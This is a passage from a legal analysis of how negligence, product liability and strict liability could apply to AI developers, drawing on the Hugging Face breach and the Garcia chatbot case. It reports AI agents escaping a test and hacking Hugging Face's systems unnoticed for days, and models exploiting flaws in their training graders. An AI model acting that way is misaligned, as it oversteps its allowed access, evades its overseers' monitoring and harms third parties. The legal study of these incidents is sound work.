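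The allegation about safeguards is the weaker one. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a model is may have to test it without its usual safeguards, since it learns little about what the model could do if the model refuses every risky request. But removing safeguards makes containment and monitoring more important, which is why the missed warnings matter so much. The state lists earlier episodes involving the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Under the Hand formula, each escape was evidence that the probability of another was high, while the burden of cutting a test off from the internet stayed about the same.

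OpenAI has since isolated its tests more thoroughly, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements like these to prove negligence, because companies might hesitate to make changes that a jury could take as an admission. A plaintiff can still use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Anthropic's accidents would be simpler to argue about, because connecting a test to the internet by mistake is an ordinary human error that a jury could find careless without any theory of how AI models behave.

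Reasonable care also applies before and after testing. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that automated grading during training can reward a model for exploiting flaws in the grader. A developer that knows this and never checks for the resulting behavior risks other people's safety. Reasonable care also includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from outside attackers and dishonest employees. A plaintiff could also compare how a developer released a model with what other developers have done. Anthropic, for example, gave one model with strong hacking abilities to selected users first, including operators of critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before other people got access.

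Such examples matter because courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is not a complete defense, however. The best-known precedent for this is The T.J. Hooper (1932), another of Learned Hand's barge cases. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have known about if they had carried radios. Few tugs did at the time, but Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice, so voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, may carry legal weight. Plaintiffs can use developers' published safety frameworks in a similar way.

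*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. In a negligence case, OpenAI could use this point to argue that even careful companies cannot yet contain their models, but a plaintiff could equally use it to argue that OpenAI knew about the danger and went ahead.

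Sometimes no known precaution would have made a model safe. Weil argues that negligence cannot deal with such cases because a court has no omitted precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In the Raine case, OpenAI instead argues that it thoroughly tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and that the model passed.

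Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing for a model that is plainly too dangerous to release. It is a weaker answer to Shavell's point about levels of activity. If a developer runs a few hundred more agents every week, each increase adds a little risk, and a jury is unlikely to find any one of them careless.

### Proving what caused the harm

Hugging Face would find causation easier to prove than most victims of AI would, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. It would still have to show that a particular omission caused its losses. If it argued that OpenAI should have isolated the test, it would have to show that isolation would probably have contained the agents. If it argued that OpenAI monitored the test poorly, OpenAI could reply that an alarm would have sounded only after the first systems had been breached, and that it should pay only for later losses. OpenAI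 would struggle to blame Hugging Face's own security, since it has said that the agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

The developer holds most of the evidence. Delangue wants companies to disclose records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did, so that outsiders can tell whether a person, a system or the AI made the mistake. In August, 15 state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve everything it had on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A victim can use discovery to get such records, but only after working out whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward, and some of the organizations that OpenAI warned later might never have found out otherwise.

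The harm must also have been foreseeable. A Lawfare commentary points out that OpenAI presents the failure as something other than negligence or a misconfigured test environment. If an AI system surprised its makers, the resulting harm sounds unforeseeable. But California's attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. The earlier escapes would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

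### When a user or a thief does the harm

In those accidents the developers were running the models themselves. When a user commits a crime with a model's help, the developer can argue that the user's decision was unforeseeable and so broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think plaintiffs can often overcome this argument, because many experts warn about serious misuse and many developers acknowledge the danger. A company that tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, for example, would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee that use.

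However, foreseeability is often not enough to make a company liable. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability even when the makers could foresee a shooting, and others have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licenses. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers need similar protection in many cases. Suppose a model teaches a beginner to code so well that the student later uses those skills to steal cryptocurrency. The developer made the theft possible, but few people would say it should be liable. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. The university may be liable, but the original developer should not be unless it had reason to distrust the university.

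Some people in the industry go further and argue that makers of general-purpose models should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible. A plaintiff has a much better case when the developer left out a specific safeguard against the harm that occurred. For example, a developer might let its model give information about suicide methods to a user in obvious distress, even though monitoring that would have detected the distress was readily available. Courts have long held that a third party's act does not excuse a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against it. A hotel that leaves its rooms unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The same reasoning applies to a developer that protects its weights poorly and loses them to a criminal group.

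The plaintiff must then show that the safeguard would have made a difference. In their example of misuse, Van der Merwe and colleagues assume that the criminal could not have built a computer worm without the developer's model. That will become harder to prove as more companies release models with similar abilities. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Once that happens, a careless developer can argue that the criminal would have used another model.

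### The suits over Hugging Face

At least two suits followed the attack, and neither is a negligence claim. Hugging Face brought neither and does not appear to have sued separately. When OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime statute. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents. The statute lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking for damage after an intrusion, which avoids the problem of economic loss, but it applies only to people who obtain access "knowingly".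 Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on section 1714.46 to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' breach of Hugging Face. LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Even if LASST proves this, OpenAI can reply that it did not know the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

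Federal law has a similar gap. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The act also expressly bars civil suits over negligent software design.

California's attorney general sued on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state does not have to show that it lost money. It is seeking a court order, any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. None of this would compensate Hugging Face for its own losses.

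A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore lose a lot of money and have no clear way to recover it. Negligence law does not require intent, but it mostly excludes economic loss. Computer-crime law covers such loss only if the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence in a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, partly because the duty of reasonable care covers so much. Most scholars who had written about AI liability by then wanted to replace or supplement negligence with something stricter. Product liability applies to things that companies sell or distribute commercially, so it would not cover OpenAI's internal test, a theft of weights or many free releases of open models. It would also be hard to apply to a developer that carelessly gives a dangerous model to the wrong customer, since the model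 may be working as intended. Negligence can cover all of these cases, provided the loss is of a kind that negligence law compensates.

The article's other main argument is that negligence takes account of a model's benefits to people who don't pay for them. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the answers are worth $50 million a year to the public, earn the developer $2 million, and lead to $5 million of harm because a few users deliberately overdose. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $3 million a year and make the model refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing as long as answering is justified, so it keeps a feature whose benefits are ten times the harm. This argument is also the center of Ramakrishnan's case against strict liability.

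The argument depends on courts recognizing when a decision was justified. A jury in a case like the Raines' hears far more about the teenager who died than about the people who got good advice. Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make developers too cautious even under a negligence standard, and suggests that judges should screen many misuse claims closely and often dismiss them early.

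Courts can decline to impose a duty of care on policy grounds, even when the harm was foreseeable. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), California's supreme court held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who caught COVID-19 from him, because of the consequences such a duty would have for the community. But the same power would let a court impressed by AI's benefits excuse developers from liability for whole categories of harm. The article leaves open how much liability for misuse would be right.

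### A duty based on what would be a crime for a person

Ramakrishnan calls the lack of a duty for most economic and emotional harm the "remedial black-hole problem". In one of the article's examples, a developer's carelessness causes a company's AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. In another, a model has sexualized conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. A human who did either could be liable, but the model is not a legal person, and the developer owes the victims no duty under existing negligence law.

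Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care by borrowing from criminal law and the intentional torts, which are civil wrongs committed on purpose, such as fraud and battery. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would break those laws if a person took them. The victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless, whereas under vicarious liability a developer would be liable for its model's "torts" however careful it had been, as an employer is for an employee's.

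The proposal fits the Hugging Face attack well. A person who broke into Hugging Face's systems would have committed a crime, so OpenAI would owe a duty to prevent its agents from breaking in. Nobody would need to prove that an OpenAI employee intended the break-in. Ramakrishnan's wording refers mostly to releasing agents, but the reasoning applies equally to agents that escape from a test.

Borrowing from other laws also limits who can sue. If the agents had taken Hugging Face offline, thousands of businesses that depend on it might have lost money. A human hacker would not normally owe damages to all of them, so neither would OpenAI. This partly addresses the concern behind the gas leak decision.

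The result would depend on which law the court borrowed from. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), the California Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer system or interfere with its operation. Hugging Face might fail that test if the agents only read and copied files. Its claim would be stronger if the court borrowed from the computer-crime statute, which counts the cost of an investigation as a loss.

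Many intentional torts also depend on what the wrongdoer knew or wanted. A salesperson who repeats a false claim commits fraud only if they knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. If an AI sales agent invents a refund policy, a court would have to decide whether that resembles a lie or an honest mistake. Hacking is easier to classify because the conduct is distinctive. Ramakrishnan suggests an alternative duty based on clear expectations of safety, which would avoid questions about a model's state of mind but give judges less guidance on the limits of liability.

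### An inference from a clear malfunction

The article's other reform concerns the burden of proving breach. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff whose family member died after a chatbot encouraged suicide can usually find enough evidence of carelessness, but finding it can be too expensive. Suppose a victim has lost $1 million and has a 75% chance of winning, but must first spend $1 million on discovery and expert witnesses. The expected award is $750,000, so it isn't worth suing. If proof of the malfunction were enough and the costs fell to $400,000, the claim would be worth $350,000 after costs, and the developer would have a reason to settle.

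Courts already allow a similar shortcut, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). In Byrne v. Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and an English court let his claim succeed without evidence of what the warehouse's staff had done wrong. Ramakrishnan would apply this reasoning when a model has clearly malfunctioned, allowing but not requiring the jury to infer that the developer had been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

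A court would need a definition of malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several, including behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, behavior that violates society's clear expectations of safety, and behavior that the developer specifically intended to prevent. The last definition could discourage developers from setting strict rules for their models, since every broken rule would help a plaintiff. To limit this problem, Ramakrishnan would also count behavior that a careful developer would have intended to prevent.

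A malfunction is evidence of negligence only to the extent that malfunctions tend to result from carelessness. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. But a careful developer can also know that a small risk remains and reasonably decide that the benefits outweigh it. A model that holds a billion conversations a day and goes badly wrong in one out of every hundred million will do so ten times a day. A single terrible conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's carelessness than a falling barrel is of a warehouse's.

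The Hugging Face attack supports a much stronger inference of negligence. Hundreds of agents operated for days outside a test that OpenAI alone controlled, and OpenAI did not notice, which is hard to attribute to chance. The proposal might therefore work better if judges considered how often and for how long a model malfunctioned, as well as how shocking its behavior was.

Another objection is that plaintiffs who can rely on a malfunction have less reason to uncover evidence of how a developer made its decisions. Such evidence can damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan answers that it would be wrong to make injured people pay for investigations that benefit everyone else, and that they will often investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The early suits partly support this prediction. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed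 months of safety testing into a week, which they would not have needed to allege if they had relied on the chatbot's behavior alone.

### Malpractice and other standards of fault

Some scholars who also prefer fault-based liability would judge developers as professionals. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which both suggest a standard of care modeled on the one for doctors. In a malpractice case, courts traditionally ask whether the defendant followed the accepted practice of the profession, and the plaintiff usually needs an expert to testify that the defendant did not. A similar standard for developers would spare juries from deciding for themselves how to test a frontier model and give developers clearer guidance on how to avoid liability.

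Medicine has a large profession with its own training and long experience of what works, while frontier AI has a handful of competing companies whose methods change every few months. If these companies' accepted practice were the standard, a precaution that all of them neglected could never support a claim, and the fact that several labs lost control of models during tests would count in their favor. The rule in The T.J. Hooper avoids this by allowing courts to find an entire industry's practice negligent. A professional standard would make more sense if someone other than the developers set it, such as a licensing body or an independent standards organization.

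Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), also favor a negligence approach, and would apply it to the people who use AI systems as well as those who design them. They propose judging AI systems by objective standards of behavior, which could mean treating a system as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. A court that adopted Ramakrishnan's wider duty could then compare an AI sales agent's false promise with fraud without deciding what the agent knew.

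## Product liability and strict liability for AI models

The jury in a product liability case mostly judges the product the developer sold, rather than the developer's conduct as in a negligence case, so a plaintiff can sometimes win without finding out how anyone at the company behaved. Plaintiffs have already brought product liability claims against AI developers. In one case against xAI, a woman alleges that the company's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She pleads negligence and all three kinds of product defect, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

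### The three kinds of defect

Courts take many of their definitions from the Restatements of Torts, which summarize the common law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements, which do not bind courts, though courts often find them persuasive. The Restatements divide product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. One accident can illustrate all three. A user photographs a wild mushroom and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to eat. The chatbot says yes, and the user eats the mushroom and suffers liver failure.

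A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's own design, as when one bottle has a crack. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. Suppose a developer designed its chatbot to send every question about wild food through a safety filter, and a fault on one server switched the filter off for an afternoon. A user who got a bad answer from that server could claim a manufacturing defect. Such cases will probably be rare, because every copy of a model normally has the same weights.

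In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that the Restatement's current definition could reach much further. The maker of an airbag intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has worked as intended even if the passenger is still hurt. But AI developers usually define a safety measure by its goal, such as filtering out harmful content. Any harmful answer that gets through then departs from the developer's intention and counts as a malfunction, however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

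A design defect affects every unit. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury might decide that people expect a chatbot not to recommend a deadly mushroom, or that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. Geistfeld would apply this test to malfunctions as well. Consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a filter to stop everything, so an occasional failure would not automatically make the developer liable. A possible weakness is that a developer could lower expectations by writing stronger warnings, which a bystander would not have read.

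The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Many states require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have sold at an acceptable cost. The poisoned user might propose a chatbot that never declares a wild mushroom edible. If the existing design causes $10 million in harm from poisonings a year, and users would lose only $1 million worth of convenience from the change, the existing design fails the test. This comparison is close to the Hand formula. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in their harm, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

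An alternative design is harder to specify for a language model than for a car. Engineers do not choose the weights one by one, so nobody can point to a faulty part and suggest a better one. The plaintiff has to propose different training data, different standing instructions or an extra filter, any of which might make the model worse at something else. But an expert with access to the model can easily test a proposal by asking the same question a thousand times with the change and a thousand times without it.

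To prove a failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the seller did not adequately disclose a danger it knew or should have known about. Suppose the developer's tests showed that the model mistook one in 50 poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, but the app's only warning was that it "can make mistakes". The user could argue that this did not disclose a deadly risk. The user must also show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. Because that is hard to prove, some courts presume that people heed adequate warnings.

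### Whether a model is a product

These claims are available only if the chatbot is a product. The Restatement defines a product mainly as a tangible item distributed commercially, but it includes other items, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that American jurisdictions have typically treated standalone software as a service, so injured people have to rely on negligence claims.

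A chatbot may also fall outside the definition of a product because its output is mostly words. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly out of concern for free speech. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. A developer sued over a chatbot's advice would argue that the chatbot is more like the encyclopedia than the charts, and the injured user would argue the opposite.

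Recent rulings conflict on whether software is a product. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. A month later, a federal judge in California held that certain design features of the platforms can be products. A federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in the Garcia case, and several bills would settle the question by statute. Haykel suggests that courts may be starting to separate the design of software from the harmful content that other people post on it. It is less clear that this distinction helps plaintiffs when a chatbot produces the content, because the chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words.

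### Harms that product law misses

Ramakrishnan shows that even if every state decided that models are products, the requirement of a commercial sale or distribution would exclude more than harms from internal tests and stolen weights. For example, a developer might give a dangerous unreleased model to an outside tester without checking who works there, and one of the tester's employees might steal it. Or a developer might use an unreleased model to promote its other products in online forums, where the model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother would have no product liability claim because the developer never sold the model.

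Whether product liability applies to an open model may depend on why the developer released it. A company that publishes a model's weights to boost its other business has arguably distributed a product, while one that publishes them with no commercial motive almost certainly has not. Courts could expand the rules to cover both kinds of release. But product liability law holds everyone in the chain of distribution liable, so a hobbyist who put the model into a free app might then be liable for its defects too.

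Sometimes the failure lies in a developer's monitoring rather than its product, as when the employees who review suspicious accounts miss a customer who plans a cyberattack over several weeks. Ramakrishnan fears that jurors told to consider "an alternative design" will give too little thought to testing and supervision. Pleading negligence as well does not entirely solve the problem, because a California appeals court held in Lambert v. General Motors (1998) that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find that the company had designed it negligently.

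Product law also developed to protect customers. It now covers bystanders, but its original focus on customers can still work against them. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the manufacturer of the fertilizer in the bomb, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer whose model helped a terrorist could similarly argue that the model was no less safe than its customers would expect. This matters because customers and the public often want different things. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model helps protect everyone from a pandemic, but it also makes the model less useful to honest biologists.

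Ramakrishnan is nevertheless open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, such as encouraging a psychotic user's delusions, because they usually suggest negligence anyway.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require a sale, so it could apply to an internal test. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

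The Second Restatement, which most courts follow, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Courts consider how likely the activity is to cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. They also consider how common the activity is, whether the place is suitable for it, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. No single factor is enough, but whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk often decides the case. The Third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

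Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models clearly meets the condition about common usage, at least for now, because it takes enormous computing resources. The dispute is then about how much risk remains after reasonable care. Weil thinks that some dangerous behavior emerges in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, reaches a similar conclusion about hacking, because models keep getting better at breaking into systems and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect.

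Renee Henson, whom Ramakrishnan cites as another defender of strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, applies the six factors to a more ordinary case, software that some hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs instead of their needs. Because less had been spent on Black patients in the past, it passed over many who were sick. Henson argues that even careful doctors could not have removed this risk, since they could not see the data behind the software's choices. But researchers later worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted and reduced the bias by 84%, so a court might conclude that the manufacturer could have prevented most of the harm with reasonable care.

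The OpenAI intrusions that prompted Porcaro's article are a poor test case for the same reason. Cutting the test off from the internet would probably have prevented them, so they look like the result of negligence. The argument is stronger for a model that deceives its developer despite the best available tests.

Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities because they see little need for strict liability where ordinary care can prevent harm. In Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid (1990), a railroad sought to hold the manufacturer of a toxic chemical strictly liable after a tank car leaked near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused, reasoning that careful maintenance can prevent such leaks. Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. For example, they hold that the danger of a gun comes from its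 misuse and not from its sale. That reasoning would protect a developer from strict liability if a customer used its model to make a weapon.

Ramakrishnan adds that as more companies become able to build dangerous models, it will get harder to argue that the activity is uncommon. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. A legislature could remove all these obstacles by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes in a model bill.

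### Whether strict liability would be a good idea

Ramakrishnan opposes such a rule even if a legislature adopts it, mainly because, as in the earlier example of medicine doses, most of a feature's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

One answer is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. An English judge took this view in 1880, after sparks from a steam engine burned a haystack. Ramakrishnan replies that real markets do not reward companies for all the good they do. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, although the benefits of vaccines far exceed the harm they cause.

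*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes keeping strict liability and subsidizing the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes for valuable kinds of AI. But a general subsidy does not change the incentive to withhold a particular feature. If a user asks for code that is probably for an honest purpose but could help in an attack, a developer that gets its grant either way still saves money by having the model refuse. Only a subsidy for answering that sort of request would help, and it is hard to imagine an agency that could set thousands of such subsidies.

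Defenders of strict liability can also propose applying it only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leaving email and medical advice to negligence. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes across-the-board strict liability for AI, and Abraham and Sharkey favor different rules for different harms. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, should count. These agents differ in how much risk they pose, which negligence already takes into account. Publishing a model that is good at hacking might even help people who protect systems more than people who attack them.

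A legislature could avoid classifying capabilities by making developers strictly liable for any harm above a certain size. However, developers are least able to pay for harms that large, and a developer with limited assets may take more care under negligence, as the earlier calculations showed. Ramakrishnan adds that under strict liability, a company's lawyers could no longer tell its executives that good safety practices might save it from bankruptcy. *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2024) offers a partial answer by combining strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for certain uses.

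### What strict liability does to evidence

Strict liability might also encourage developers to release models in ways that make it harder for victims to prove a model was used. Suppose a model helps someone do $100 million of damage. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, its logs would give the victims a 90% chance of proving that the attacker used it. If the developer had published the weights, there would be no such logs, and the chance would be 20%. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $90 million for an attack with the hosted model and $20 million for one with the published model. Publishing would reduce its expected liability even if it made an attack twice as likely.

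Negligence reverses the incentive if hosting the model was reasonable and publishing it was careless, because the developer then owes nothing for the hosted model but still expects to pay $20 million for the published one. This simplifies Ramakrishnan's argument that strict liability makes evidence of causation more costly to a developer without penalizing it for choosing the riskier kind of release.

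Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite missing evidence. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not identify which company had made the pills. California's supreme court let them sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. This approach would be harder to apply to AI, because DES was the same drug whoever made it, while some models are much more dangerous than others. A statute could instead require developers to keep records, or presume that a developer that destroys its records caused the harm.

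Weil also argues that strict liability makes a victim's case easier to prove. If a developer skipped a safety test, a victim suing in negligence must show that the test would have revealed the problem and changed the developer's decision. Nobody can establish that by examining a model's weights. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that when carelessness is clear, judges already relax the requirement to prove that it caused the harm. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a woman died after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court accepted that the overdose, and not just the drug, had caused her illness, because overdoses make such illnesses more likely. This approach would help victims less when their evidence of carelessness is weak.

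### Treating the developer as an employer

Some scholars prefer vicarious liability, under which developers, and sometimes users, would be liable for an AI system's acts as employers are for torts their employees commit in the course of their work. If a model defrauded a customer, the victim could recover the lost money without showing that the developer owed a duty to prevent economic loss. Ramakrishnan accepts that this is an advantage over existing negligence law.

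The comparison with employment is imperfect. An employer is usually not liable for what an employee does on an unrelated errand. If a user tells an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation along the way, a court would have to extend the rule to hold anyone liable. A developer also doesn't control a model that someone has downloaded. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that trains a young person for work and has no say over what he does in a later job.

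The victim must also show that the model committed a tort. This may be simple if the model hired a hitman, but harder if it was careless. Suppose the chatbot called the mushroom edible because it relied on a faulty database supplied by its developer. The court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer, when the obvious question is whether the developer should have checked the database.

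Some scholars would compare a model's error rate with that of human professionals. This comparison works only while the professionals do the job without the model. Once nearly all doctors use the same model for a diagnosis, its error rate becomes the normal one, so the model can never fall below the standard. There may be no sensible comparison group for a general assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

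Vicarious liability could also distort a developer's choice of safeguards. Checking users' identities might prevent more misuse than training a model to refuse suspicious requests. But if a model helps every verified user regardless of warning signs, its behavior is more likely to look careless, so the developer has a reason to prefer refusals. Courts could keep ordinary negligence claims alongside vicarious liability, which would fill many of the gaps it leaves but would not remove this incentive.

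### The European Union's approach

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still deciding. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Like American law, it excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

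Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ramakrishnan notes that the previous directive, from 1985, already referred to what "a person" may expect, which suits bystanders better than a test based on what consumers expect. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if the company refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. This presumption is similar to the inference that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to allow in negligence cases.

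Under the directive, only individuals can claim, for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim. The directive does not treat pure information, such as the text of an e-book, as a product, and a European court may have to decide whether a chatbot's advice about mushrooms also counts as pure information. A developer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has chosen otherwise. That defense could protect developers in the cases Weil worries about most, where a model is dangerous in a way that nobody yet knows how to detect.

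## The lawsuits filed so far

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida had to consider, with little to guide her, whether a chatbot app is a product, a question European legislators have settled by statute. One defendant, Character Technologies, runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk with AI characters. Few people would call the company a frontier developer, but Google was also a defendant, and the judge's order is probably the fullest American ruling so far on a death that followed conversations with a chatbot.

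### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and attached to a character modeled on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. According to the summary of her allegations in Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media for his troubles, and his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and asked the character whether it wanted him to come home. The character said yes, and he died moments later.

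Garcia's case rested mainly on how the company designed the app. She alleged that the company let children in without checking their ages, made its characters pass for real people and allowed sexual conversations with minors. In testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) also criticized chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a remedy. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to find that the First Amendment barred the claims, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists Garcia's claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death,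 unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim and let most of the case proceed.

The company had argued that its app was a service. Conway treated it as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as the missing age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Design and ideas will be hard to separate at a trial. A parent who argues that an app should have ended a conversation about suicide is criticizing its design, but the jury can judge that criticism only by reading what the chatbot wrote.

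The claims also went forward against the company's two founders and Google, as Garcia's lawyers noted in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit* (2025). Garcia alleged that Google supplied a component of the app and helped the founders build it. Frontier developers should probably worry more about this part of the ruling than the rest, since they sell model access to thousands of companies that build apps on their models.

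In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order doesn't bind any other judge, even in the same courthouse. Other plaintiffs can infer that the defendants thought it was worth paying to end the case.

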